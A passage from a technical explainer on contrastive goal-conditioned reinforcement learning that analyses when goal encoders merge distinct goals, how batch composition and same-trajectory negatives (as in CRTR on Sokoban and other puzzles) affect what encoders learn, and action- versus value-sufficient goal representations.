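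The occupancy describes what followed each action in the data, whatever goal the agent was pursuing. An action that starts the best route to g can therefore score badly if the agent seldom took the rest of that route. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that each round of training approximately improves the policy, but their proof assumes a finite set of states and actions, an ideal critic, and a filter on the data. The filter discards trajectories that would have been much more or less likely had the agent been pursuing the goal it actually reached. They left the filter out of their main experiments because it sometimes hurt performance.

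InfoNCE leads to almost the same critic, with one difference. It compares the candidate goals for a single action, so adding the same number to all of that action's scores multiplies the numerator and denominator of the loss by the same factor and changes nothing. The ideal critic is then

$$f^*(s,a,g)=\log\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)}+c(s,a)$$

where the offset c(s,a) can be any function of the state and action. This is a problem for the policy, which has to compare different actions for the same goal. If the offset is 0 for the push to the left and 3 for the push to the right, their scores for the left edge become 1.39 and 2.31, and the policy learns to push the box the wrong way. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, likewise note that InfoNCE alone does not make scores comparable between actions.

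Eysenbach and colleagues deal with this by adding a small penalty on the squared logarithm of the denominator, which pulls the offsets towards a common value. Another solution is to reverse the comparison, so that the critic picks the right state–action pair for each goal. The offset then depends only on the goal, so it cannot change which action scores highest. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) both use this reversed loss.

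### When an ideal encoder may merge two goals

If two goals g and g′ have the same embedding, the critic gives them the same score for every state and action. For the ideal critic, this is possible only if

$$\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)}=\frac{p(g'\mid s,a)}{p(g')}\quad\text{for every recorded }(s,a)$$

An ideal encoder may merge two goals only if no recorded state–action pair predicts one better than the other, after allowing for how common each goal is. This follows from Eysenbach and colleagues' formula, although they do not draw the conclusion themselves. The InfoNCE offset does not change this, because it cancels when we compare two goals for the same state–action pair. By Bayes' rule, the condition also means that the same state–action pairs preceded both goals, in the same proportions.

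The ideal critic often requires this merger. If the φ vectors span the whole embedding space, two goals that score equally against every φ vector must have the same embedding, because any difference between their embeddings would change at least one score.

Suppose a lamp beside the table flickers at random in the data, and is on 30% of the time regardless of what happened before. A switch would turn it steadily on or off, but nobody pressed it in the data. Both goals have the box at the left edge, one with the lamp on and the other with the lamp off.

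| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all goals | 3% | 7% |
| Share after a push to the left | 12% | 28% |
| Share after a push to the right | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Ideal score, push to the left | log 4 | log 4 |
| Ideal score, push to the right | log 0.5 | log 0.5 |

The scores are the same for both goals, so an ideal encoder can merge them. This is harmless for the behaviour in the data, since no recorded action changed the chance that the lamp was on. It becomes harmful once an agent can use the switch. An agent told to leave the box at the left edge with the lamp off will push the box correctly but ignore the switch, and the lamp will be on 30% of the time. The embedding is then not action-sufficient, because the best action depends on whether the goal has the lamp on or off, which the embedding leaves out.

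An agent that continues to explore may press the switch by accident. The press then predicts the state of the lamp, so merging the two goals is no longer ideal. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't add presses that the data lacks. Even when the data includes presses, minimizing the loss may do little to separate the goals. If one recorded action in a thousand is a press, and nothing else predicts the lamp, separating the goals improves the average loss by at most 0.001 × log(1/0.3), or about 0.0012, while guessing in a batch of 256 gives a loss of log 256, or about 5.55.

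The example depends on the lamp flickering. If the lamp stayed on or off for minutes at a time, a state with the lamp on would predict goals with the lamp on. An ideal encoder would then have to represent the two goals differently, even though no recorded action affected the lamp. Features that never change within a trajectory, such as the walls in Sokoban, are the easiest to predict this way.

The condition doesn't cover goals that are missing from the data. Eysenbach and colleagues trained an agent from images to push a black object on a white table, then changed the colours. Its success rate fell from 78% to 73% with a red object and to zero with a yellow table. Neither colour had varied in training, so the loss gave no reason to expect such different results. The colour changes affected the current camera image as well as the goal image, so the failure may not come from the goal encoder.

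### Why seeing the original goal does not help the policy

The policy in this method receives the original goal, but it learns from the critic's scores, which are the same for two merged goals. Training adjusts the policy's action a in the direction that raises the score fastest,

$$\nabla_a f(s,a,g)=\left(\frac{\partial\phi(s,a)}{\partial a}\right)^{T}\psi(g)$$

The goal enters this expression only through ψ(g), so if two goals have the same embedding, the critic pushes any given action in the same direction for both. The policy's outputs for the two goals might still differ by accident, but the critic does not train the policy to match each output to the right goal. If the embeddings are close but not identical, the two pushes differ by at most the distance between the embeddings times how strongly φ responds to the action.

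When the agent learns from a fixed dataset, Eysenbach and colleagues also train the policy to imitate the recorded actions that led to each goal. Imitation uses the original goal, so it can separate two goals that the encoder merged by mistake, if different actions led to them. It does not help with the flickering lamp, because whenever the condition for an ideal merger holds, the same actions led to both goals from any given state, and imitation teaches the same behaviour for both.

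Swaminathan and colleagues give the policy the current state and, in place of the original goal, the direction and distance from the current position's embedding to the goal's. This raised the average success rate on seven of nine tasks. On PusherEasy, in which a robot arm moves a cylinder to a target, the rate rose from 4.4% to 55.4%. A policy with the same number of parameters that received the original goal reached only 4.7%, so the larger network does not explain the gain.

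This design gives the policy useful information about routes, but it also makes the policy depend completely on the encoder to tell goals apart. The goals in these experiments were coordinates, which an encoder is probably less likely to merge than photographs.

### What a limited batch can miss

The ideal critic is based on unlimited comparisons, but training compares each action with only the goals in its batch. Suppose one candidate goal in 10,000 is a twin of the action's true partner, differing from it only in the feature that matters. In a batch of 256, each action has 255 negatives, and the chance that at least one is a twin is 1 − 0.9999²⁵⁵, or about 2.5%. In a batch of 2,048, the chance is about 18.5%.

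We can also calculate how much the loss penalises an encoder for merging every goal with its twins. Suppose the encoder assigns zero probability to all other negatives. If the batch contains k twins, the true partner gets a probability of 1/(1 + k), and the loss is log(1 + k). The third column below shows this loss averaged over batches.

| Batch size | Chance of meeting a twin | Average loss from the merger | Ceiling on the information estimate |
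|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2.5% | 0.018 | 8 bits |
| 512 | 5.0% | 0.035 | 9 bits |
| 2,048 | 18.5% | 0.14 | 11 bits |
| 4,096 | 33.6% | 0.26 | 12 bits |

The last column comes from a result by van den Oord and colleagues, who showed that InfoNCE gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the two items in a pair. In this setting, mutual information measures how much the state and action reveal about the goal. The bound is

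$$I(s,a;g)\ \ge\ \log N-L$$

where N is the batch size and L is the loss. Since L cannot be negative, the estimate on the right can never exceed log N. At N = 256 this is 8 bits, which is the information needed to pick one item out of 256.

The ceiling applies to the estimate, not to what the encoder can hold. Suppose a million goals are equally common and each action leads to exactly one, so an action carries about 20 bits of information about the goal. An encoder can give each goal a different vector, but the estimate from batches of 256 still cannot exceed 8 bits.

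An estimate close to the ceiling therefore doesn't rule out aliasing. If the encoder merged the million goals in pairs, it would lose one of the 20 bits. But both goals of a pair would appear together in only about one comparison in 3,900, so the estimate would fall by less than 0.0003 bits.

### Why hard negatives get more weight

When a difficult negative does appear in the batch, it gets extra weight, as in the linear encoder described earlier. The gradient shows how much. Let Lᵢ be the InfoNCE loss for action i, φᵢ the vector of that state and action, and pᵢⱼ the probability that the critic assigns to goal j as its partner. Then

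$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial\psi(g_j)}=p_{ij}\,\phi_i\quad(j\ne i),\qquad \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial\psi(g_i)}=-(1-p_{ii})\,\phi_i$$

Training moves each embedding against its gradient, so it repels every negative from φᵢ in proportion to the probability that the critic wrongly assigns it. In the earlier batch of three pushes, the critic assigned a probability of 0.117 to the far edge and 0.016 to the right edge for the push to the left, so the far edge was repelled about seven times as strongly. A twin with the same embedding as the true partner can have a probability of up to one half.

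In *Stabilizing Contrastive RL*, Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) make this argument for the loss computed separately for each pair. This loss gives a negative with score f a weight of σ(f), so a score of 2 gives a weight of 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. They conjecture that contrastive training finds hard negatives automatically, but only with large batches and other training changes.

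The extra weight cannot help if the twin is missing from the batch, or if the network has merged the actions along with the goals. Suppose two actions with vectors φ₁ and φ₂ lead respectively to two goals that share an embedding, and no other candidate gets any probability. The first action pushes the goals apart along φ₁, each with a weight of one half, and the second pushes them apart in the opposite direction along φ₂. Together they separate the goals in the direction φ₁ − φ₂. If φ₁ = φ₂, the pushes cancel and the goals stay merged, even though both are in the batch.

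### What batch size, normalisation and depth changed

Zheng and colleagues tested several changes on a simulated robot arm that learned from 250,000 recorded steps, with both the state and the goal given as images. Success rose with batch size, then levelled off somewhere between 512 and 4,096, and they settled on 2,048. They also added layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer to a standard mean and variance. Removing it lowered performance by 24.5% on a task that requires the arm to push a block aside and open a drawer.

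Changing the initial weights produced the largest reported gain from any single change to the training. Zheng and colleagues initialized the last layer of each encoder with weights between −10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹², so that all the embeddings started nearly identical. On a drawer task, this raised success to 82%, from 33% with a range of ±10⁻⁴. Starting close to complete collapse can therefore help if training then separates the goals. Success was about 12 percentage points lower with ±10⁻¹⁶ than with ±10⁻¹², which they attribute to the embeddings collapsing.

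In these experiments, embeddings with 16 dimensions led to considerably higher success rates than those with 128 or 512, and a small image network reached 81% while a much larger one reached 28%. Zheng and colleagues attribute both results mainly to overfitting.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite for agents that collect their own data. They deepened the policy and both encoders from 4 layers to 64, and counted how many of each episode's 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal.

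| Task | Steps near goal, 4 layers | Steps near goal, 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 |
| Ant-like robot, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant-like robot, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Larger batches made little difference to the 4-layer networks but helped the deeper ones, which suggests that a small network may not be able to use the extra negatives. Layer normalisation was again essential. With fixed datasets, however, increasing the depth from 4 layers to 64 sharply reduced performance in two of three environments.

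Not all of these gains come from a better goal encoder. When Wang and colleagues varied the depth of the policy and the critic separately, the critic's depth mattered more for pushing with the arm, and the policy's mattered more in the ant's big maze. Deeper networks also explore better. To isolate this effect, they trained a deep and a shallow network on data collected by a third network. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. This fits the condition for ideal mergers, since even a powerful encoder cannot learn distinctions absent from its data.

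### Longer action sequences and early failures

Giving the critic several actions at once can extract more distinctions from the same data. *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single action in φ(s,a) with a sequence, usually of three actions. This raised performance by an average of 31.7% on manipulation tasks with fixed datasets, and success by 93.1% on tasks where the agent collected its own data.

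A critic that received the state and one action picked the true future goal out of a batch about 4.5 percentage points more often than a critic that received only the state. With 30 actions, the gain over the state-only critic was about 9.5 points. The state alone already provided most of the information, so the loss depends only weakly on distinctions that the agent's actions control.

Longer sequences also make the condition for an ideal merger stricter. The prediction from a single action averages over everything the agent did next, so two goals can look equally likely after the first action but not after the whole sequence. For example, if it takes three moves to reach and press the lamp's switch, the first move may give almost no information about the lamp.

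But a more accurate critic did not always produce a better agent. On a task with a single cube and noisy data, success peaked at about 72% with sequences of five actions and fell to nearly zero with 30, although the critic's accuracy was still rising. When Korniak and colleagues transferred what the 30-action critic had learned to one that scored five actions, success recovered to about 50%. The 30-action critic contained the information, but the policy could not learn to produce such long sequences from it. In the ant's hardest maze, extra depth gave no advantage over action sequences: a 2-layer network with them matched a 16-layer network without them.

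Li and colleagues found that with the standard method, even an ideal critic may give similar scores to an action that reaches the goal safely and one that reaches it just before a fall. When a robot falls and the episode ends, training draws positive goals only from the steps before the fall, as though they were the robot's whole future. If the robot falls after 10 more steps, those steps cover only 9.6% of the discounted future at γ = 0.99, but training gives them the same total weight as the steps of a much longer trajectory.

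Here the method confuses actions rather than goals. Li and colleagues correct this by giving short trajectories less weight and adding a term for the chance of survival to the policy's score. On nine of 12 tasks in which robots often fail, the corrected agents spent much longer at the goal than the originals. On the other three, they spent about as long or longer.

### Did any of these studies measure aliasing?

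None of them counted how many pairs of different goals had the same or nearly the same embedding. Success rates cannot show how many goals were merged, because an agent may fail for many other reasons. The accuracy measured by Korniak and colleagues is more direct evidence, but a random batch seldom contains another goal with nearly the same embedding as a given goal, so a critic could score well while merging many goals.

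Eysenbach and colleagues compared the critic's gradients for different goals in a spiral maze and found that training made them less alike. Wang and colleagues plotted the critic's scores in a maze where the agent must first move away from its goal to get around a wall. The 4-layer critic gave high scores near the start, because the goal was close in a straight line, while the 64-layer critic's scores followed the route through the maze. They also plotted the φ vectors, which embed states and actions rather than goals, along one successful trajectory. The vectors near the goal were tightly clustered in the shallow network but spread out in the deep one.

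Zheng and colleagues examined a failure that looks much like aliasing. In a task of moving a green block, some earlier methods moved the arm to its position in the goal image but left the block where it was. One of these methods gave a high score to a state in which the arm was in the right place but the block was not, while the improved contrastive critic gave that state a low score. This suggests that the critic distinguished the two positions of the block, but the evidence is a plotted example, not a rate over many goals.

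Bastankhah and colleagues came closest to testing the effects of aliasing directly, by creating it themselves. They studied an agent that always pursues the same goal in a four-room maze, and fixed the embeddings of a patch in one room to match the goal's embedding. The agent visited that room much more often, and often detoured to the patch even when it reached the true goal. The experiment shows that aliasing can change where an agent goes, but not how often training produces it.

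They also explained why the patch attracted the agent. If φ(s,a) equals the average embedding of the states that follow, then φ(s,a)·ψ(g) is the average similarity between those states and the goal. The agent can therefore raise the critic's score by spending time in states whose embeddings resemble the goal's, even if those states are not the goal. When Bastankhah and colleagues gave a whole room the negative of the goal's embedding, the agent avoided the room and found other routes.

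Some confusion between states and the goal seems to help this agent explore. At the start of training, nearly every state has an embedding close to the goal's. Training then moves the embeddings of states the agent has visited without success away from the goal's, so the agent goes on to states whose embeddings are still close to it. When Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the embeddings with a table storing a separate score for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience.

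## Sokoban: an encoder that learns the walls and ignores the boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked targets. In *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive encoders on 100,000 recorded games. Each game had a 12-by-12 board, four boxes and its own random layout of walls.

The purpose of the embeddings is to guide a search for solutions. A program can use the rules of Sokoban to list every board reachable in one move, so the search needs no policy or action input. It estimates which of those boards is closest to being solved from the distance between each board's embedding and that of the solved board. One encoder therefore embeds both the current board and the goal. The critic gives two boards a higher score the closer their embeddings are. A positive pair is two boards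 from the same game, and the negatives are boards from the other games in the batch.

Standard contrastive training failed at this task. The encoder picked the true partner almost 100% of the time from very early in training, but the distances between its embeddings correlated poorly with the number of moves between boards. On a two-dimensional plot, the boards of each game formed a tight, isolated cluster. Such plots distort distances, so the poor correlation is better evidence of the failure than the clusters are.

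The encoder could succeed at its training task without using the boxes. The 512 pairs in a batch usually come from 512 different games, so the walls alone are enough to identify the true partner.

### What ignoring the boxes costs

Suppose an encoder records only the walls, so that every board in a game has the same embedding. It makes mistakes only when the batch contains another pair from the same game. If training draws 512 pairs independently from the 100,000 games, this happens to a given pair about 0.5% of the time. The encoder then can't distinguish between the two boards, and the loss for that pair is log 2.

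Ignoring the boxes raises the average loss over all pairs by about 0.0035, whereas guessing among all 512 candidates gives a loss of 6.24. Learning the walls therefore achieves nearly all of the possible reduction in loss.

### Context and the changing part

Ziarko and colleagues write each state as sᵢ = (c, fᵢ), where the context c stays the same throughout a trajectory and fᵢ changes. In Sokoban, c contains the walls and targets, and fᵢ contains the positions of the player and the boxes.

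Let X be a state, X₊ a later state from the same trajectory, and C the context. Standard contrastive training raises a lower bound on the mutual information I(X; X₊). Ziarko and colleagues propose drawing negatives from states with the same context. Training then raises a lower bound on I(X; X₊ | C), the information the two states share once the context is known.

The chain rule for mutual information connects the two quantities. It splits what X and C together reveal about X₊ in two ways:

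$$I(X_+;X)+I(X_+;C\mid X)=I(X_+;C)+I(X_+;X\mid C)$$

Every board shows all its walls and targets, so C reveals nothing about X₊ that X does not already reveal. The term I(X₊; C | X) is therefore zero, which leaves

$$I(X;X_+\mid C)=I(X;X_+)-I(X_+;C)$$

For example, suppose there are a million equally common layouts, so the layout carries about 20 bits, and that within a known layout the current board provides another 3 bits about the later one. The two boards then share 23 bits. An estimate from batches of 512 cannot exceed 9 bits, and the layout alone provides more than that. If all the negatives share the layout, only the 3 bits about the player and the boxes are left to learn.

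An ideal critic would learn about the boxes either way. Its score is log p(x₊ | x)/p(x₊), up to an offset that doesn't matter here. For two boards from the same puzzle, p(x₊) equals p(c)·p(x₊ | c), so

$$\log\frac{p(x_+\mid x)}{p(x_+)}=\log\frac{p(x_+\mid x)}{p(x_+\mid c)}+\log\frac{1}{p(c)}$$

The first term on the right is the ideal score when the negatives share the context, and the second is the same for every board in the puzzle. An ideal critic therefore ranks the boards of one puzzle in the same order with either kind of negative. The wall-only encoder results from limited training, during which encoding more than the walls barely reduces the loss.

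### Why the walls win early in training

Jing and colleagues' analysis of a linear encoder suggests why the Sokoban encoder learns the walls first, although Ziarko and colleagues do not make this argument. In that analysis, a feature's weight grows if partners differ in it less than unrelated items do, and shrinks if they differ more. Moves in the game change some features between partners, as strong alterations to a photograph do. The walls never differ between partners, so their weight would grow.

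We can compare the growth rates by assuming that progress runs from 0 at the start of a game to 1 at the end, and that the later board in a pair is equally likely to come from any point after the earlier one. The mean squared difference in progress is then 4/36 between boards in the same pair and 7/36 between boards from different pairs. If the mean squared difference in the walls is also 7/36 between games, and 0 within a game, the weight on the walls grows at a rate proportional to 7 − 0 = 7, and the weight on progress at a rate proportional to 7 − 4 = 3.

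By the time the weight on the walls has grown a hundredfold, the weight on progress has grown only about sevenfold. The encoder can then identify most partners by their walls, and training slows almost to a stop.

If all the negatives come from the same game, the walls are identical across partners and negatives, so their growth rate is zero. Progress still grows at its old rate. The Sokoban encoder was a nonlinear image network, so this calculation explains the direction of the effect but cannot predict its size.

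### Drawing several pairs from each game

In practice, engineers may not know which features are context. Someone seeing a Sokoban board for the first time could not tell that the boxes move and the walls do not. The practical method of Ziarko and colleagues, CRTR, avoids this problem by changing only how training builds each batch:

1. Choose 256 trajectories instead of 512.
2. List each trajectory twice. The number of repeats is the repetition factor.
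3. For every entry in the list, draw a state and a later state. The two entries for one game usually give boards from different moments.
4. Compute InfoNCE over all 512 pairs as before. Ziarko and colleagues use the reversed loss, which picks the right earlier state for each later one.

Each later board now has 511 negatives, one of which comes from the same game. A wall-only encoder gives that negative the same score as the true partner, so it assigns the partner a probability of one half, and its loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss from ignoring the boxes is now about 200 times as large as before. The same-game negative also provides nearly all the repulsion, because InfoNCE gives hard negatives more weight.

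Ziarko and colleagues also tried an apparently simpler fix, keeping the ordinary batch and giving each pair one extra negative from its own trajectory, but the resulting encoders performed poorly. Rescaling the extra scores made the method about as good as CRTR on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with 10 moves, but not on those scrambled with 15 or 20. In Sokoban, only CRTR gave consistent improvements. Ziarko and colleagues suggest that an extra negative's embedding can drift arbitrarily far away because the extra negative, unlike every negative in CRTR, has no positive pair to pull it back.

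A repetition factor of 2 helped in every puzzle, but more negatives from the same trajectory were not always better. High repetition factors did considerable harm in many of the puzzles, though little in Sokoban, and using only same-trajectory negatives lowered performance.

*Contrastive Variational Reinforcement Learning for Complex Observations* (2020) had already used negatives from the same trajectory in reinforcement learning. It compared each state with every other observation in a batch of sequences, including those from the state's own sequence, so that the model would learn how a scene changes over time.

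### Results on five puzzles

Ziarko and colleagues tested their encoders on 1,000 instances of each of five puzzles. Besides Sokoban and the Rubik's Cube, they used the 15-puzzle, Lights Out and Digit Jumper. In the 15-puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles around a 4-by-4 frame. In Lights Out, pressing a cell switches it and its neighbours on or off. In Digit Jumper, the player crosses a 20-by-20 grid, and the number in each cell sets the length of the next jump.

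CRTR had one of the highest success rates on every puzzle when the search always explored the most promising board next. Its largest improvements over standard contrastive training were in Sokoban and Digit Jumper, the two puzzles in which part of the board never changes. We would expect this if the fixed features caused standard training's weaker results.

In another test, the program used no search and made whichever move led to the board with the embedding closest to the goal's, for up to 6,000 steps.

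| Puzzle | Fixed throughout a game | CRTR without search |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Walls and targets | Low success rate |
| Digit Jumper | Numbers on the grid | Nearly all solved |
| Rubik's Cube | Nothing | All solved, in 449 moves on average |
| 15-puzzle | Nothing | Nearly all solved, in 82 moves on average |
| Lights Out | Nothing | Nearly all solved |

Without search, the standard contrastive encoder took an average of 1,830 moves on the Cube and 120 on the 15-puzzle. CRTR's solutions to the Cube were still long, since no scramble needs more than 26 moves and a beginner's method takes about 100. Adding search cut CRTR's average to 57 moves, but it then solved only 63% of the Cubes within its limit of 6,000 positions.

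The Cube has no fixed context, yet CRTR still helped. Ziarko and colleagues point out that each turn leaves much of the Cube unchanged. In the more scrambled part of a trajectory, counting the differences between two Cubes distinguishes true pairs from false ones 90% of the time. Features that change slowly can thus provide a shortcut similar to the one a fixed context provides.

The weak result for Sokoban without search probably has more to do with the game than with the encoder. A player can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make a puzzle unsolvable, whereas the program can undo any turn of a Rubik's Cube.

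Encoders whose embedding distances better matched the number of moves also tended to solve more puzzles. The correlation was 0.89 for 12-by-12 Sokoban, 0.80 for 16-by-16 Sokoban and 0.90 for the Cube, each calculated from 96 short training runs that varied the network size and the way of measuring distance.

However, these experiments could not show an agent competently reaching the wrong goal. The program always works on the puzzle it is given, and a run counts as a success only if it solves that puzzle completely. A poor embedding makes the search longer or causes it to fail, but it cannot make the program solve a different puzzle.

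The tight clusters suggest soft aliasing, since a puzzle's starting and solved boards may have similar embeddings. If an agent used that similarity to test for success, it might record a success before moving any boxes. Ziarko and colleagues did not use the embeddings this way.

### The same shortcut in videos and block stacking

Researchers had seen a similar failure before the work on Sokoban. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) tested encoders that learn by predicting future embeddings, using videos of a moving dot. The encoders captured the dot's position well when the background noise changed at every step, but failed when the noise stayed fixed.

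*Contrast encodes inductive bias* (Gulati and Nemenman, 2026) reproduced this failure with a contrastive loss and also found it in videos of a real pendulum. Gulati and Nemenman added a noise pattern that stayed fixed within each trajectory, then trained a small model to read the position of the dot or the pendulum from the embedding. When the negatives came from other trajectories, this small model did little better than guessing under strong noise. When all the negatives came from the same trajectory, its errors were close to those of an encoder trained directly on the correct positions.

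The remedy has limits in these videos too. Each trajectory must cover a representative range of the system's movement, or the negatives will be too similar to the true partner for the encoder to learn much from them. With the moving dot, the remaining errors were largest when the noise changed over roughly the length of a trajectory, rather than staying fixed or varying quickly.

A fixed feature can dominate an embedding even if it takes up little of the image. In an experiment described in *Predictive Closure* (2026), a small pattern took over most of the embedding when it stayed fixed within each sequence, but the encoder ignored it when it changed at random with every observation.

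In the extreme case, which *H-JEPA* (2026) calls slow-feature collapse, the embedding depends only on the background and so stays constant throughout an episode. This can happen without complete or dimensional collapse. Even if a Sokoban encoder gave all the boards in each game the same embedding, thousands of wall layouts could still spread its embeddings over every dimension.

Yan, Cho and colleagues, in *Scaling the Horizon of Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, found the shortcut in an agent that collects its own data. The agent stacks simulated blocks by moving them directly, without a robot arm. No feature of the scene permanently identifies the trajectory, but the blocks move so slowly that a future state usually looks much like the current one. When the agent controlled the forces on the blocks, picking the candidate closest to the current state identified the true partner nearly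 100% of the time.

A repetition factor of 2 was not enough on a task with four blocks, even in an easier version where the agent chose target positions instead of forces. Success stayed below 20% with one or two pairs per trajectory, rose substantially with six, and rose further with 12, but 48 added little. This fits the earlier calculation, because an encoder that identifies only the trajectory has a loss of log 12, or about 2.48, when each trajectory supplies 12 pairs.

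Yan and colleagues combined 12 pairs per trajectory with a smaller bonus for random actions. The agent could then stack four blocks by controlling the forces directly, a task on which the standard method made no progress. Deeper networks did not help the standard method, even on the easier version. With the new training, deeper networks made some of the hardest tasks partly solvable, though results varied more between runs.

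### When the context is part of the goal

Training with negatives from the same trajectory rewards the encoder less for recording anything that stays fixed. This is mostly harmless in Sokoban, because the player cannot move the walls or leave the puzzle, and so never has to choose between the solved boards of two different puzzles. The encoder still has to account for the walls, since they determine how many moves remain, but it does not have to identify the layout. In Ziarko and colleagues' plot, CRTR gave similar embeddings to boards at similar stages of different puzzles.

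For other tasks, the same change could merge goals that an agent needs to tell apart. If a lamp stays on or off throughout each recorded trajectory, standard contrastive training can lower its loss by separating "lamp on" from "lamp off". But if all the negatives come from the same trajectory, the lamp is the same for every candidate, and the encoder can merge the two goals without raising its loss. An agent that later gains access to the switch may then ignore it, whichever goal it is given.

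A robot trained on recorded trajectories that each stay inside one room could fail similarly. If told to take a box to a shelf in another room, it might take the box to the matching shelf in the room where it started.

Some systems need an embedding that identifies the context. *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a drone to carry different payloads, which affect how it should fly but stay the same throughout an episode. Positive pairs share a payload, and negatives come from episodes with other payloads. The same arrangement led the Sokoban encoder to learn the walls, but here it trains the encoder to recognise the payload, which is the information the controller needs.

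CRTR lies between these extremes. With a repetition factor of 2, about 510 of the 511 negatives still come from other puzzles, so ignoring the walls would still raise the loss substantially. Suppose an encoder ignored the walls and only sorted boards into ten equally common stages of play, with partners always at the same stage. About 52 candidates would then tie as the match for each later board, and the loss would be about 4. An encoder that ignored the boxes would have a loss of 0.69. The identity for I(X; X₊ | C) assumes that all the negatives share the context, so it overstates the pressure on CRTR to discard the walls.

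It is less clear how much information about the walls CRTR discards. Ziarko and colleagues estimated I(X; X₊ | C) from the embeddings and found that training increased it with CRTR but not with the standard method. This shows that CRTR's encoder learned more about how the boards change, but it does not measure how much information about the walls remained. Training a classifier to recover the wall layout from the embedding would test this directly.

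Engineers could also add trajectories in which someone presses the lamp's switch. Negatives from those trajectories can show the lamp in the other state, so the encoder can lower its contrastive loss by representing the two goals differently.

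## When merging two goals changes what the agent does

Merging two goals changes an agent's behaviour only where the goals require different actions. An encoder can merge such goals even if it records exactly how hard each one is to reach, because two goals that are equally hard to reach may lie in opposite directions.

### Equal values, opposite actions

Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, illustrate this with an agent on a number line. The agent moves one step left or right at a time and receives a reward of −1 on every step until it reaches its goal. The optimal value V*(s,g) is the total reward that the best policy collects on the way from state s to goal g, with each later reward discounted by a further factor γ. On the number line it is

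$$V^*(s,g)=-\frac{1-\gamma^{|s-g|}}{1-\gamma}$$

The value depends only on the distance |s − g|. From position 0, the goals at −1 and +1 both have value −1, but the first requires a step left and the second a step right.

The goal encoder in this example takes both the current state and the goal, so the embedding is z = ψ(s,g). If z = s − g, the embedding gives both the distance and the direction to the goal. If z = |s − g|, it still determines the value exactly, but from position 0 the goals −1 and 1 both have the embedding 1. A policy that receives only the position and the embedding then lacks the information to choose the right direction.

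### Value-sufficiency and action-sufficiency

To state this in general, let S be the state, G the goal, Z the embedding, A the best action and V the optimal value. Hyeon and colleagues define two gaps:

$$\Delta_A=I(A;G\mid S,Z),\qquad \Delta_V=I(V;G\mid S,Z)$$

Δ_A and Δ_V are both conditional mutual informations. Δ_A measures how much information the original goal adds about the best action once the state and the embedding are known, and Δ_V measures the same for the value. An embedding is action-sufficient if Δ_A = 0 and value-sufficient if Δ_V = 0.

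Suppose the goals at −1 and +1 are equally common and the agent is at 0. With z = |s − g|, the two possible best actions are equally likely, and knowing the goal would determine which one is best, so Δ_A = log 2, or about 0.69. z already determines the value, so Δ_V = 0. With z = s − g, both gaps are zero.

Δ_A limits how well any policy can do with a given embedding. Let P(A | S,G) be the probabilities of the best actions when the goal is known, and let π(A | S,Z) be the policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Hyeon and colleagues prove that the policy's average error splits into two parts:

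$$\mathbb{E}\,D\big(P(A|S,G)\,\|\,\pi(A|S,Z)\big)=\mathbb{E}\,D\big(P(A|S,Z)\,\|\,\pi(A|S,Z)\big)+\Delta_A$$

More policy training can reduce the divergence on the right, which is the modelling error, but it cannot remove Δ_A, the error due to the embedding. The proof factors the ratio P(a | s,g) / π(a | s,z) into P(a | s,g) / P(a | s,z) times P(a | s,z) / π(a | s,z). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over goals gives the two terms.

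Another decomposition shows why preserving the value is not enough. If an embedding is value-sufficient, then

$$\Delta_A=I(A;G\mid S,V)-I(A;Z\mid S,V)$$

I(A;G | S,V) is the information the goal gives about the best action beyond what the value gives, and I(A;Z | S,V) is how much of it the embedding keeps. On the number line, knowing the value leaves log 2 of uncertainty about which way to go. The embedding s − g removes all of this uncertainty, while |s − g| removes none.

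The formula follows from the chain rule. I(A;G | S,V) is the sum of I(A;Z | S,V) and I(A;G | S,V,Z) because Z depends only on S and G. A value-sufficient embedding determines V in each state, so we can drop V from the last term, which then becomes Δ_A.

### Exact measurements in the Discrete Cube

Hyeon and colleagues built a small world, the Discrete Cube, in which a computer can calculate both gaps exactly. An agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid containing a red cube and a blue cube. Its six actions are moving in each of four directions, picking up a cube and placing it. Each goal specifies one cube and the cell where the agent should leave it, so there are 32 goals. The world has 4,352 reachable states. Excluding trivial cases, such as those where the cube is already in place, leaves 120,960 state-goal pairs.

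A breadth-first search finds the shortest solution for every pair, and therefore all the best actions. The researchers compared four embeddings that they wrote by hand:

| Embedding | What it keeps | Δ_A | Δ_V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Gripper contents, target cube, displacements from agent to cube and from cube to goal | 0 | 0 |
| Signs | The same, but only the signs of the displacements | 0.0003 | 0.99 |
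| Distances | Gripper contents and the two distances | 0.08 | 0 |
| Value only | The optimal value | 0.23 | 0 |

They also generated 2,000 embeddings at random, for example by rounding distances or dropping the identity of the target cube. For each embedding, they took the best policy for an agent that knew only the state and the embedding, and ran it 50 times on each of 600 tasks. The agent had six more steps than the shortest solution needed, up to 30.

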